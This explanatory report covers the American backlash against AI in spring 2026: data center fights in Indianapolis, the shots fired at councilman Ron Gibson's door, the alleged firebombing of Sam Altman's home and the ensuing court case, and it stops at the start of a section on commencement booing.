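# The American Backlash Against AI in Spring 2026 and the Attacks on Sam Altman's and Ron Gibson's Homes

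## What was the backlash against AI in spring 2026?

The backlash against AI in spring 2026 was a broad public reaction in the United States against artificial intelligence and the companies that build it. Most of it was lawful. People told pollsters they distrusted the technology, residents fought data center construction near their homes, and graduates booed commencement speakers who praised AI. Two attacks on homes occurred in the same weeks. On April 6, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data center. On April 10, a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Neither attack injured anyone.

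By mid-May, national news outlets were reporting all of this as one story, and The Wall Street Journal called it a rebellion. Much of the anger was about data centers, and the backlash is hard to understand without knowing what they are and who decides where they go.

### Data centers and how they get approved

A data center is a building that houses and runs large computer systems made up of servers, storage devices and the network equipment that connects them. The Congressional Research Service, which does research for Congress, gives roughly this definition in *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). Data centers are older than the AI boom. Scott (2026), in *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*, a policy brief from the Rockefeller Institute of Government, calls them the backbone of the internet and lists cryptocurrency and cloud storage alongside generative AI as reasons for their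 recent growth. AI companies need data centers to train models and to run them each time a user asks a question.

Technology companies were building many data centers. The IEA reported in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that capital spending by five large technology companies passed $400 billion that year, and it expected this spending to grow another 75% in 2026, to about $700 billion. Data centers' electricity demand rose 17% in 2025, while electricity demand worldwide rose 3%. The power needed for a single AI task was falling fast, but the total kept rising because more people were using AI. Wiseman (2026), at Penn State, cites an estimate that the United States had more than 3,000 working data centers as of April 2026 and more than 1,500 others in some stage of development. Such counts vary a good deal depending on the definition of a data center.

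The federal government encouraged the boom but did not pick the sites. State and local governments have historically regulated data centers, as Legis1 notes in its summary of another Congressional Research Service report. For years, the decisions came out of zoning hearings, utility planning and economic development negotiations, as FOX 29 explained in *What exactly is an AI data center?* Few people outside the affected area had reason to follow them.

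In Indianapolis, for example, Metrobloks, a Los Angeles developer, wanted to build a $500 million data center on nearly 14 acres in Martindale-Brightwood, a historically Black neighborhood. According to Mirror Indy (2026), a local newsroom, the company needed permission because the building would be nearly twice as tall as the area's guidelines recommend, closer to the road and short of parking spaces. The city had no zoning category for data centers. After a first hearing in February, the request went to the Metropolitan Development Commission, which approved it 6–2 on April 1. The City-County Council had the final say. According to WFYI (2026), the city's public radio station, the council usually passes the commission's decisions in a batch, but the councilor for the district can "call down" a project for a separate vote. Gibson, the councilor for this district, said he would not. On May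 4 another councilor, Jesse Brown, tried to pull the request from the agenda and failed, and the council approved it, according to WFYI's *Indianapolis council approves data center for Martindale-Brightwood* (2026). The shots at Gibson's door came between the commission's vote and the council's.

Local governments approve data centers mostly for the money. A Louisiana development official quoted in OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026) estimated that over five years a single Meta project would pay construction workers $1.3 billion and bring in almost $1 billion in taxes. States compete for such projects with tax exemptions, which reduce the gain. In Indianapolis, a Metrobloks project was estimated to bring in $10 million a year in property tax, and the company pledged $2.5 million for housing and infrastructure in the neighborhood. Its chief executive said the infrastructure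 money could rise to $20 million, depending on the size of the tax break. Cierra Johnson, who led the residents' opposition, called the $2.5 million "pennies in exchange for our health and well being."

Opponents who could not stop a particular project often asked for a moratorium, a temporary legal halt on approving or building data centers. According to Indy Politics, the moratorium that Indianapolis councilors took up in the summer would run to the end of 2027 and cover only new projects, so Metrobloks could still build. By mid-June, a statewide moratorium had passed in New York. In *The data center backlash that's uniting America*, Engelfried (2026) took this as a sign of how fast the movement was growing.

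### The complaints

People who disliked AI that spring gave roughly five reasons.

- AI takes jobs. Kareen Gill, a recent graduate of American University quoted in NPR's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026), said internships and entry-level posts were already getting scarcer. Writers, illustrators, voice actors and musicians had a grievance of their own, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels*, described: companies had trained the systems on their work without asking or paying.
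- Data centers push up electricity bills and use up water. Consumer advocates also suspected that confidential deals between developers and utilities left ordinary customers paying part of the cost, as the Associated Press reported in a story carried by WDBO.
- AI harms children. Parents worried about schooling and about mental health.
- A handful of companies are gathering too much power. The Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren both made this complaint, and Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) sets their statements side by side.
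- Advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently end human control. Researchers call this existential risk, and some prominent ones have warned of it publicly.

People usually complained about data centers' water and electricity use together, but electricity is the bigger issue at any scale. American data centers used less than 1% as much water in 2023 as farms used for irrigation, according to Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026). Generating the centers' power takes roughly 12 times as much water as they use directly, but Axios says this still changes little nationally. A single large site can strain a local watershed, though, so a town may be right to worry about water even though national use is small. Data centers used about 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate cited by the Congressional Research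 Service, and demand has grown since.

People had different complaints. WFIU/WTIU (2026) reported that residents of Martindale-Brightwood raised concerns about soil already contaminated with lead, and about noise, water and power demand. They also objected to tax breaks for a building that would offer few long-term jobs. A data center that only stored photographs would have raised the same objections. One sign at the April 1 protest read "Data centers are the new redlining," after the old practice of refusing loans to Black neighborhoods. Maggie Simmons, a graduating student in Denver who told NPR she would probably have joined the booing, cited the planet, minority communities and jobs as concerns. The man accused of the Altman attack had written about "our impending extinction," according to the federal complaint quoted in OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*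 (2026).

These positions can lead to different judgments of the same project. If a developer built a data center in an empty desert, with its own power plant and no need for anyone's water, most of the Indianapolis objections would no longer apply. Someone who expects AI to cause human extinction would still object just as much, because they see the danger as coming from the models and their builders, wherever the machines are.

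A New York Times report that the Miami Herald also ran described critics from the populist Steve Bannon to the progressive senator Bernie Sanders, with reasons "as varied as their backgrounds." It found that they shared two beliefs: that technology companies cared more about making money than about the effect on regular people, and that the money would go to Silicon Valley's very rich while everyone else carried the costs. Brookings goes further and treats the fights over data centers as a proxy for worry about AI in general. That may be true in places, but Brookings supports it only with journalists' interpretations (a Reuters line and a Vox headline), and it fits poorly with what people in Martindale-Brightwood said they minded.

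### The spring in dates

Federal prosecutors have charged a 20-year-old Texas man over the events of April 10. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) notes that a complaint only alleges crimes and that the defendant is presumed innocent.

The shooting reported on April 12 belongs in a timeline of what people were reading about, but probably not in a count of attacks on AI executives. Early that morning, police went to a report of "possible shots fired" in Altman's part of San Francisco, and they later arrested two people and seized three guns. The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026) mentions neither Altman nor AI. Officers booked the pair for negligent discharge, which means firing a gun recklessly and does not require a target. An OpenAI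 spokesperson told Fox News (2026) that the incident had no connection to Altman and that nothing indicated anyone was targeting his home. The Next Web (2026) still counted it as the second security incident at the property in three days. Quiroz-Gutierrez, writing in Fortune on April 14, began by saying the home "was attacked twice in three days" but acknowledged further down that the pair's target was unclear.

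| Date (2026) | Event | Kind of event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1 | Indianapolis's development commission approves the Metrobloks data center, 6–2, as residents protest | Lawful opposition | Mirror Indy |
| April 6 | Someone fires 13 shots at Ron Gibson's front door and leaves a note reading "No Data Centers" | Violence | WDBO |
| April 10 | A man allegedly throws a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, then threatens OpenAI's headquarters | Violence (alleged) | U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California |
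| April 12 | Police investigate possible gunfire near Altman's home and arrest two people | No known link to AI | Fox News |
| May 4 | The full Indianapolis council approves the data center | Lawful opposition | WFYI |
| May 8 | University of Central Florida graduates boo Gloria Caulfield, a real estate executive | Heckling | NPR |
| May 15 | University of Arizona graduates boo Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google | Heckling | NPR |
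| By May 19 | The Wall Street Journal reports an American "rebellion" against AI | Press account | Political Wire |

The "backlash" in spring 2026 included four things, which involved very different numbers of people. The largest was public opinion, as expressed in polls. Answering a poll takes little effort, and people who criticize AI in one may still use it every day. Chetan Jaiswal, who worked on a Quinnipiac University poll that March, told NPR that people were "not rejecting AI" but had begun asking questions.

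Organized lawful opposition takes effort and usually targets a pending decision. In Indianapolis it involved six months of meetings, dozens of people outside the City-County Building, and clergy and neighborhood leaders speaking at the hearing. Nationally, membership of Facebook groups opposed to data centers grew from about 90,000 in December to 360,000 in May, according to Raw Story's *Industry giants panicking as opposition to AI intensifies with unprecedented speed* (2026). Joining a group is easier than sitting through a rezoning hearing, so this growth is better evidence of spreading interest than of the number of activists.

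Heckling is also lawful, but it involves no demand and needs no organization. Several thousand graduates in a stadium can boo a sentence about AI without agreeing on what they want done. The violence consists of two incidents, the Gibson shooting and the Altman attack, in cities about 2,000 miles apart. A poll that finds wide distrust of AI is very weak evidence of how many people would do anything like that, and a shooting reveals very little about the views of people who signed up to speak at a hearing.

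### How the events became one story

The Wall Street Journal did the most to present these events as a single backlash. Political Wire's *The American Rebellion Against AI Is Gaining Steam* (2026), posted on May 19, reproduces the Journal's headline and two paragraphs of its report. The Journal described consumers angry about energy prices, workers afraid of layoffs and parents worried about their children, all part of a "wave of anger" that had led to protests, influenced elections and "spurred isolated acts of violence." According to Raw Story's summary, the report also covered the booing of Schmidt and Caulfield, both April attacks, and a Missouri town whose voters had removed council members over a data center.

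The Journal called the violence isolated, but "spurred" is a causal claim, and the events in the report do not establish it. The note at Gibson's door was about data centers, while the writings that prosecutors attribute to the accused man in San Francisco were about extinction. One wave of anger could conceivably have pushed two people with such different complaints toward violence, but showing that would take evidence about each of them, not just the fact that both incidents happened within one week.

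Others had connected the events before the Journal did. Quiroz-Gutierrez had linked the two attacks and the Missouri vote a month earlier, before the commencement speeches, and Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) came out on May 17. But other outlets retold the Journal's version, and some details changed. Raw Story described Gibson as a councilman "who had approved a data center," although by April 6 only the commission had voted and Gibson had only spoken in favor. Entrepreneur's *Americans Are Furiously Rebelling Against AI* described "Molotov cocktails thrown at CEO homes and bullets fired at city councilmen's doors," although there had been only one firebomb and one councilman's door.

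## What happened at Sam Altman's home, and what is known of the motive?

Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from the Houston suburb of Spring, Texas, on the morning of the April 10 attack on Altman's home. He has since pleaded not guilty in state court. Most of what the public knows about the attack comes from the people prosecuting him, and his lawyers may dispute any of it at trial. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026) gives the fullest account. FBI agent Alexis Villalobos swore the statement on April 13 to get an arrest warrant and notes that it contains only the facts needed for that purpose, so it is unlikely to include the defense's best points.

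### The morning of April 10

According to Villalobos, Moreno-Gama went to two neighboring houses that Altman owns in San Francisco and threw a lit Molotov cocktail at about 3:37 a.m. It started a fire at the top of a driveway gate, and he fled. Security cameras filmed the throw, and the complaint includes stills from the video.

He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, about 3 miles away. Accounts differ slightly on the times. The San Francisco District Attorney's press release, *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026), puts the attack on the house at 3:30. The Associated Press story that OPB carried puts it at about 4:00 and the scene at the headquarters less than an hour later. Villalobos's times put the two events nearly an hour and a half apart.

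At about 5:00, he allegedly hit the glass doors of the headquarters with a chair. Security staff told investigators he said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside, though Villalobos gives his words only "in sum and substance," as a paraphrase. The guards stopped him from getting in, according to the San Francisco District Attorney. Police recognized him as the suspect from the house, Fox News reported, and arrested him. He had incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document with him. Nobody was hurt at either place.

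The complaint refers throughout to "Victim-1" and "Company-1", who are clearly Altman and OpenAI. Both confirmed that they were the targets, as Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*.

The San Francisco District Attorney alleges that Moreno-Gama came from Texas with a knife, a gun, ammunition and a list of targets, but Villalobos lists neither a knife nor a gun among the things officers took from him when they arrested him. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, later relayed a San Francisco Chronicle report that a housekeeper had found a firearm in Moreno-Gama's hotel room two days after the attack. If that is the gun the prosecutors mean, he did not have it with him when police arrested him.

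### What he allegedly wrote

The best evidence of motive is the document that police took from him. Villalobos describes it as having three parts:

- "Your Last Warning," with Moreno-Gama's name under the title. The writer states that he "killed /attempted to kill" Altman. He also explains that, since he is going to urge others to kill, "I must lead by example." This part lists the names and addresses of people who appear to be board members and chief executives of AI companies, and investors.
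- "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction," which discusses the danger of AI to humanity.
- A letter to Altman, to be read "if you make it." If Altman survived, the writer would take it as "a sign from the divine to redeem yourself."

On the day of the attack, Moreno-Gama apparently emailed a similar version to people at his former college in Texas. The phrase "killed /attempted to kill" and the letter's "if" suggest that he wrote the document before he knew how the attack would turn out. They also suggest that he expected Altman might die, which is very important to the charge of attempted murder.

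According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, the document also asked readers to join his movement. The attack was thus allegedly meant both to punish Altman and to set an example for people who shared his fears, and the document's list of names gave them further targets.

SFist's *Two Arrested in Shooting Near Sam Altman's Home Following Separate Firebomb Attack* (2026) summarized the Chronicle's findings about posts that appear to be his. In the weeks before the attack, he had written at length about his fears of AI, including in a Substack essay called "A Eulogy for Man." He wrote that many technology leaders "lack strong morals," and he cited Elon Musk's warnings about AI and allegations about Altman. He had also posted on an online forum run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns lawfully for a halt to frontier AI development and says he had no role in the group.

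All of this points to one motive, a fear that AI will wipe out humanity combined with a belief that the people building it can't be trusted. The published excerpts contain nothing about electricity bills, water, data centers or jobs. They are short, and the full document may cover more, but if he had been angry about a data center in Texas, prosecutors would have had no reason to leave it out.

Lozano and Oyekanmi noted, as did several other outlets, that the attack came days after The New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman. The suspect's reported movements make it less likely than the timing suggests that the article provoked him. According to hotel records that Maxwell described, he first checked into a San Francisco hotel on April 6. SFist reported that the article came out that day, and the shots at Ron Gibson's door in Indianapolis were also fired on April 6. If the records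 are right, he had probably left Texas before he could have read the article or news of the shooting. Both could still have influenced him over the next four days.

According to the same records, he spent the night of April 8 in Redding, a small city in far northern California, and returned to the San Francisco hotel on April 9. The authorities have not explained why he went to Redding.

### The charges

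State and federal prosecutors both charged him on April 13, in separate cases that cover the same events.

| Case | Charges | Possible sentence |
|---|---|---|
| State, for the attack on the house | Attempted murder (two counts), attempted arson, arson of a gate, and four charges of possessing or using an incendiary or destructive device | 19 years to life, for the state charges |
| State, for the events at OpenAI's headquarters | Attempted criminal threats, possession of a flammable substance, attempted arson of an occupied building | Included above |
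| Federal | Attempted damage and destruction of property by means of explosives | 5 to 20 years |
| Federal | Possession of an unregistered firearm | Up to 10 years |

The firearm charge is for a destructive device, not the gun from the hotel. Federal law counts such a device as a firearm and requires its owner to register it, and Villalobos confirmed that Moreno-Gama had not registered one. The other federal charge applies to property used in interstate commerce, or in activity that affects it, which is why the complaint mentions that OpenAI does business across state lines.

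The state charges of attempted murder require prosecutors to prove that the defendant meant to kill someone, but neither federal charge does, so his intent is mostly a matter for the state court. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reported that "local and federal prosecutors" had filed attempted murder and other charges, but only the state case includes attempted murder.

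Brooke Jenkins, San Francisco's district attorney, called the attack "an attempt on Mr. Altman's life." The second count of attempted murder concerns a security guard at the house, according to OPB. Prosecutors seem to have less evidence for this count. The document is about Altman, and the federal complaint does not mention a guard at the house. Jenkins's office alleges an intent to murder Altman "and anyone in the house at the time," but prosecutors have not yet made public anything Moreno-Gama wrote or said about the house that would support this. His alleged statement to the guards about killing anyone inside referred to the headquarters.

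Moreno-Gama does not face terrorism charges, though some news reports gave the impression that he does. In a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, U.S. Attorney Craig Missakian promised to treat the attack as domestic terrorism "if the evidence shows" that Moreno-Gama was trying to change public policy or coerce officials. OPB's story quoted the promise without the condition, and Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reported that the attack "was being treated as an act of domestic terrorism." The evidence for such a motive could be read either way. A man who hopes to frighten AI executives into stopping, or to inspire others to attack them, may want to change how the country deals with AI, but the published excerpts do not include a demand addressed to any government.

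### The defense

Moreno-Gama, who had been working at a pizzeria and attending community college before the attack, first appeared in court on April 14. His public defender, Diamond Ward, told reporters afterward that he had a history of autism and mental illness and had been going through "an acute mental health crisis." Ward called the case "clearly overcharged" and "a property crime at best," noting that nobody was injured. Ward also said prosecutors were exploiting a vulnerable young man's illness to win a billionaire's support and score political points.

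His parents said in a statement through the public defender's office that he was a loving son who had never been arrested before, and that they had been trying to get him effective treatment. They are not neutral, but if their account is true, they saw that he was ill before he had any legal reason to claim an illness.

Jenkins replied that the evidence showed an intent to murder, and that she would have brought the same case if the victim had been "any average San Franciscan." Judge Kenneth Wine found that Moreno-Gama was a danger to the public and kept him in jail. Wine also barred him from contacting or going near Altman, OpenAI and other AI executives if he is ever released, Bloomberg Government reported.

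Ward was making two arguments, and the one about injuries is weaker. Attempted murder requires an intent to kill and a real step toward doing it, but nobody has to be hurt. Throwing a firebomb at a house at 3:37 in the morning, when people are likely to be asleep inside, could well be such a step, and the document is strong evidence of the intent. The defense can point out that the fire was at a gate and that the man in the video left right after throwing the device. A jury might doubt that someone determined to kill would stop there, but it would still have to account for the document.

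The argument about illness could matter more, because California lets a jury consider evidence of a mental disorder when it decides whether a defendant intended to kill. The defense's account had become more specific by July, when Ward said that Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). That is a much stronger claim than a "crisis," since psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations.

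Ideology and illness may both have contributed to the attack, though the two sides in court have some reason to treat them as rival explanations. The FBI's Matt Cobo, who was running the San Francisco office, stressed that the attack was "planned, targeted and extremely serious." But people with psychosis can book hotel rooms and write letters, so the days of preparation do not show that Moreno-Gama was well. Some respected researchers also think that AI could cause human extinction, so holding that belief is not a sign of illness in itself. He may have picked up a belief that many healthy people hold and, while ill, reached a conclusion about it that almost none of them would accept. Without a published psychiatric evaluation, nobody outside the case can tell how much the illness contributed, or when it began.

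### The case from May to July

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5. News came out in June that police were investigating whether he had help. According to Maxwell, they wanted to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel on April 8 to ask for a late checkout for him, and who they thought might be a co-conspirator.

The woman's call about a late checkout is weak evidence of a conspiracy, since a friend or relative who knew nothing about an attack could have made it. But it suggests that she knew where he was staying two days before the attack, so she would be worth finding in any case. The state and federal charges describe him as acting alone, and ABC7 San Francisco's report on the case a month later does not mention her.

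Maxwell also reported that Moreno-Gama's lawyers were seeking mental health diversion. Under this California procedure, a judge can pause the case while a defendant with a qualifying diagnosis is treated, and can dismiss the charges if the treatment goes well. The judge must also decide whether the defendant is suitable, including whether treating him in the community would put the public at too much risk. Wine had already called Moreno-Gama a danger to the public in April, so his suitability could be hard to show. Diversion would leave the federal charges in place.

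At a July 8 hearing, the court heard that the defendant did have a qualifying diagnosis. Ward told reporters afterward that the defense was not pursuing diversion "at this time" and that the defendant was now receiving treatment. It is not clear whether his lawyers had changed their minds since June or were waiting for a better moment. Ward said that the district attorney's "false narrative" would be exposed at the preliminary hearing or later.

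Moreno-Gama had asked for more time, and the judge set his preliminary hearing for August 19. At this hearing, a California judge decides whether the evidence is enough to send a defendant to trial. Prosecutors only have to show probable cause, a much lower standard than what a conviction requires, so a ruling in their favor would reveal little about how a jury might decide. But the hearing would be the first time a judge weighed the evidence for attempted murder with the defense able to challenge it.

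The traceable news coverage stops there. Whether the August hearing took place, and whether a judge sent the case to trial, remains unconfirmed.

### The gunfire on April 12

Two days after the firebombing, someone apparently fired a gun from a car near Altman's home. Early headlines treated this as a second attack. The Washington Examiner's *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO's home after last attack* (2026) did so even though the article acknowledged that police had not mentioned Altman or a motive. Engadget's *Two suspects have been arrested for allegedly shooting at Sam Altman's house* did too, although its first sentence said only that the house "may have been the target."

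The details came mostly from the San Francisco Standard, a local news outlet that had seen a police report. Fox News, relaying the Standard's account, said a Honda stopped near the property at 1:40 a.m. and someone fired from the passenger window. Altman's guards heard a shot, the car sped away, and a camera recorded its license plate. SFist reported that a passenger fired a single round as the car drove past. The San Francisco Police Department referred only to a "possible shooting" and said officers responded at 2:56 a.m., more than an hour after the Standard's time for the shot. Detectives traced the car to its owner, a 25-year-old woman, and arrested her and a 23-year-old man.

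Police did not announce any conclusion about a target. They booked the pair only for negligent discharge, not the more serious California crime of shooting at an inhabited house, so they probably had no good evidence at that point that anyone had aimed at Altman's home. But they described the investigation as still open.

OpenAI, not the police, said the gunfire was unrelated to Altman. Still, the company had good reason to take any threat to its chief executive seriously two days after a firebombing, and it is hard to see why it would play down a real one.

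It is also unclear whether the pair were charged. Fox News reported that police had "charged" them, but police had only booked them, which means recording the suspected crime. The district attorney decides whether to file charges, and the published accounts of the arrests do not cover that decision.

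## What happened at Ron Gibson's home in Indianapolis?

Four days before the Altman attack, someone fired a gun at the front door of Ron Gibson's home in Indianapolis while he and his 8-year-old son were inside. Neither was hurt. The shooter left a three-word message and got away, whereas police in San Francisco quickly arrested a suspect in the Altman attack, who was carrying a long document about his reasons.

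### The night of April 6

Most of the well-known details come from Gibson, not the police. WRTV's *‘No Data Centers’* carried his full statement, in which he said someone fired 13 rounds at the door between about 12:45 and 12:50 a.m., a few hours after Easter Sunday, and left a note reading "No Data Centers." He also provided the photographs of the bullet holes and the handwritten note. The bullets hit a few steps from the dining table where his son had been playing with Legos the day before.

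Mirror Indy (2026) reported that, according to the Indianapolis police department, officers arrived at about 9 a.m., found evidence of gunshots and believed the shooting was an "isolated, targeted incident." The department's statement, as local outlets reported it, did not give the number of shots or mention the note. A police task force on violent crime took the case with help from the FBI. Good Morning America (2026) reported that an FBI spokesperson told ABC News the city's police were in charge.

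Gibson gave two slightly different accounts of waking up. He said in his written statement that the sound of gunfire woke him and his son, and that he ran to reassure the boy. That evening he told reporters that they woke to breaking glass and he only realized in the morning that gunfire had broken his storm door, according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting*. The second account would explain why police did not arrive for eight hours. It also suggests that he worked out the number of shots later, perhaps from the holes. The accounts are easy to reconcile, since people who wake to gunfire may not recognize it.

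### The shooter and the motive

Police had arrested no one by May 4, WFYI reported, and no news of an arrest had emerged by early December. The shooter and the motive are unknown, and the note is the only public evidence of why the shooting happened.

The shooter most likely opposed data centers and wanted to frighten Gibson. The shots came five days after a city commission approved a project Gibson had publicly supported. Gibson said the note was on his doorstep, while The Indiana Lawyer's *Indy police, FBI investigating shots fired at City-County Council member’s home* reported that it was under the doormat. Either way, someone walked up to the door to leave it, so these were not stray bullets.

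But the writer of the three-word note didn't mention AI or say what they disliked about data centers. They may not have lived in Martindale-Brightwood, the neighborhood where the project was planned, since developers had proposed data centers in several parts of the city. Someone with a different grudge against Gibson could also have used the dispute as cover, though there is no evidence of that.

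### The project that Gibson supported

Metrobloks wants to put up two buildings on the site of a drive-in theater that closed in the 1980s. Gibson thought the neighborhood would benefit from putting the long-empty land to use. In a letter of support that Mirror Indy described, he wrote that the project would create short-term construction jobs and later some long-term work, such as landscaping and building maintenance. He thought his constituents were confusing it with other, larger data centers. In March, the same commission had approved a larger data center in the city, proposed by another company, Sabey, and covering roughly 18 football fields.

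Gibson also wrote that the data center would not compete with residents for water, and he was probably right if the company's figures are accurate. Metrobloks says it would fill its cooling system once and then recirculate the water. According to WFYI's figures, the two buildings would need about 66,500 gallons in total, around a tenth of an Olympic swimming pool. The company's answer about electricity is weaker. It said the center would get its power through contracts with AES Indiana, the local utility, and would not draw from the residential grid. But AES also supplies the city's households, so a separate contract doesn't settle whether their bills would rise.

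Residents also had objections unrelated to cooling. Railroads and lead smelting had shaped the neighborhood for decades, and when those industries closed, they left contamination that residents have spent years trying to clean up. The site is close to homes, a public library and one of the area's only grocery stores. Josh Riddick, an organizer with the Black Church Coalition, told Mirror Indy that if the city allowed a data center there, one could go anywhere.

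Gibson was one of only two people who sent letters supporting the project. Several dozen wrote against it, including state senator La Keisha Jackson. In March, the Indianapolis NAACP changed its position and sided with the opponents, Mirror Indy reported. People who don't mind a project rarely write letters about it, so the letters were not a fair sample of the district. Still, Gibson must have known that he was going against most of the people who had spoken up. When the commission approved the project on April 1, a news photographer photographed him smiling while audience members shouted at him.

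### Did Gibson vote for it?

Gibson had not voted for the data center before the shooting, though some outlets reported that he had. The headline of the Washington Examiner's *Indianapolis city councilman says house was shot at* (2026) put the shooting "after voting in favor of new data center." The April 1 vote was by the Metropolitan Development Commission, whose members are appointed, and Gibson attended as a supporter of the project. The Indiana Lawyer correctly reported that he "spoke in favor" of it, as he had in February, when a hearing examiner recommended approval. The City-County Council, where he has a vote, approved the project four weeks after the shooting, and WFYI's report on that meeting doesn't give his vote.

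However, as the district's councilor, Gibson could have called the project down for a public hearing and a separate vote, a power that probably mattered more than his own vote. Axios described his refusal to do so as "nearly guaranteeing" that the project would pass. Councilor Jesse Brown tried to pull it from the agenda on May 4 but failed because, as Indy Politics explained, the request had to come from Gibson. So opponents were right that Gibson could have slowed the project more easily than any other councilor, even though he had not yet voted on it.

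### Responses to the shooting

Gibson did not change his position. "This will not deter me," he said in his statement, and he told reporters that evening that he had made the right decision. He said the project would help the district "move from blight to opportunity."

The council met that night with extra security. Its president, Maggie Lewis, apologized to Gibson for what had happened and called it unacceptable. Many other councilors also condemned the violence, according to Axios. Mayor Joe Hogsett promised to use all available resources to find whoever was responsible. ABC7 Chicago's *Shooter fires at home of Indianapolis city-county councilor* (2026) reported that Metrobloks also called the violence unacceptable.

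The project's opponents condemned the shooting within hours. Protect Martindale-Brightwood, a group residents had formed to fight the data center, said it would "not allow violence to define this movement." It restated its objections and promised to pursue them through "lawful action," according to WFYI's *Targeted shooting at home of Indy city-county councilor includes anti-data center message* (2026). The group had a practical as well as a moral reason to respond quickly, because the council had not yet decided and the shooting could have discredited all the project's opponents. Nothing made public connects the group, or any other known opponent of the project, to the shooting.

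### The project after the shooting

After the shooting, the council still approved the data center at its May 4 meeting. At the same meeting, councilors passed a nonbinding resolution from Brown that urged the commission to pause approvals of "high-impact data centers."

In July a council committee voted 10–3 for the moratorium on new data centers, with Democrats in favor and Republicans against. Lewis had proposed it, and Hogsett supported it. Two of the Republicans complained that it did not define a data center. The full council was due to vote on August 10, and the moratorium would exempt Metrobloks.

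This change followed pressure on councilors that began before the shooting. Residents had been fighting Metrobloks for six months by April, and Google had withdrawn a proposal in another part of the city in 2025. Brown cited Google's withdrawal when he said the moratorium should have come sooner.

By the fall, the main dispute was about tax breaks. Three developers had asked for them, with different results.

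| Developer | Tax breaks | Who had to approve them | Status in early December | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabey | $240 million | Commission | Approved in September | Focal News |
| DC Blox | $113 million | Council and commission | Request withdrawn on December 2 | Fenwick |
| Metrobloks | $56 million or $183 million | Commission | Hearing expected on December 16 | Benson; Focal News |

DC Blox, a Georgia company, wanted to build a $2 billion campus on the east side. A council committee recommended against its tax breaks in November, and the company withdrew its request five days before the full council was expected to vote. Michael-Paul Hart, a Republican councilor who supported the project, said there was "no path forward on votes" (Fenwick, 2026, *DC Blox pulls request for $113M in tax breaks*). The company could still build, and said it would keep working with the community.

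Residents of Martindale-Brightwood can't count on the same result. Focal News' *Martindale Brightwood Residents Face Unelected Board in Data Center Tax Fight* (2026) is the most recent account of their position, but it names no reporter, so its details are less certain than those from the city's established newsrooms. It explains that the DC Blox site was in a special district where the city sets aside growth in tax revenue for development, and diverting that money required a council vote. The Metrobloks site is not in such a district, so its tax breaks need only four votes on the commission, which had seven sitting members in December, four appointed by the mayor's office and three by the council. The same commission approved the rezoning 6–2 and Sabey's tax breaks 6–1 and 5–2, so Metrobloks probably has a better chance there than with the council.

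The size of the Metrobloks tax package is unclear. Indianapolis Business Journal's *Indy development staff recommend $56M in tax breaks for Martindale-Brightwood data center* (2026) put it at $56 million in July, and *Residents leave data center meeting with more questions than answers* (Benson, 2026) repeated that figure in October. Focal News puts the savings at more than $183 million. The lower figure may leave out savings for future tenants, who would have received $92.5 million of the $113 million in the DC Blox package, with the rest going to the developer. That could account for the gap, but none of these reports confirms this.

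Metrobloks pledged $2.5 million to the neighborhood in April and had raised its offer to $22.5 million by October, on the condition that the city approves the package. Benson reported that many residents at an October meeting still didn't want the data center at all. Cierra Johnson, who lives near the site and has led much of the opposition, said she had considered moving away.

Rejecting the tax breaks would make the project more expensive but would not necessarily stop it. Opponents also have a court case alleging improper land use, though Focal News gives no further details about the claim. If the case succeeded, it could threaten the project more directly than a vote on taxes.

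### The 2027 election

All 25 council seats and the mayor's office are on the ballot in November 2027. Opponents of data centers were thinking about that election well before the shooting. Mirror Indy (2026) reported that after Gibson and two other councilors spoke at a church forum in January, one resident wrote on Facebook that she hoped "a lot of people" would run for the council. In April the Black Church Coalition warned Gibson and other councilors who seemed to be going against their constituents on data centers that they would face opposition at election time. By early December, data centers had prompted campaigns against sitting councilors, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026).

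The proposed moratorium would expire less than two months after the election. As Indy Politics pointed out, no current councilor would have to vote on ending or extending it before facing voters. This would suit councilors who would rather not take a side, but it would help Gibson less, as he is in his third term and has already defended Metrobloks at two public hearings, in a letter and on the night after the shooting.

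## Why did graduates boo commencement speakers who praised AI?

In May, a month after the attacks in Indianapolis and San Francisco, graduates at several American universities booed commencement speakers who praised AI. Students who explained the booing to reporters mostly talked about jobs. Some also thought the speakers were advertising a product. At the University of Arizona, many had a separate reason to object to their speaker.

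### Three speeches in eight days

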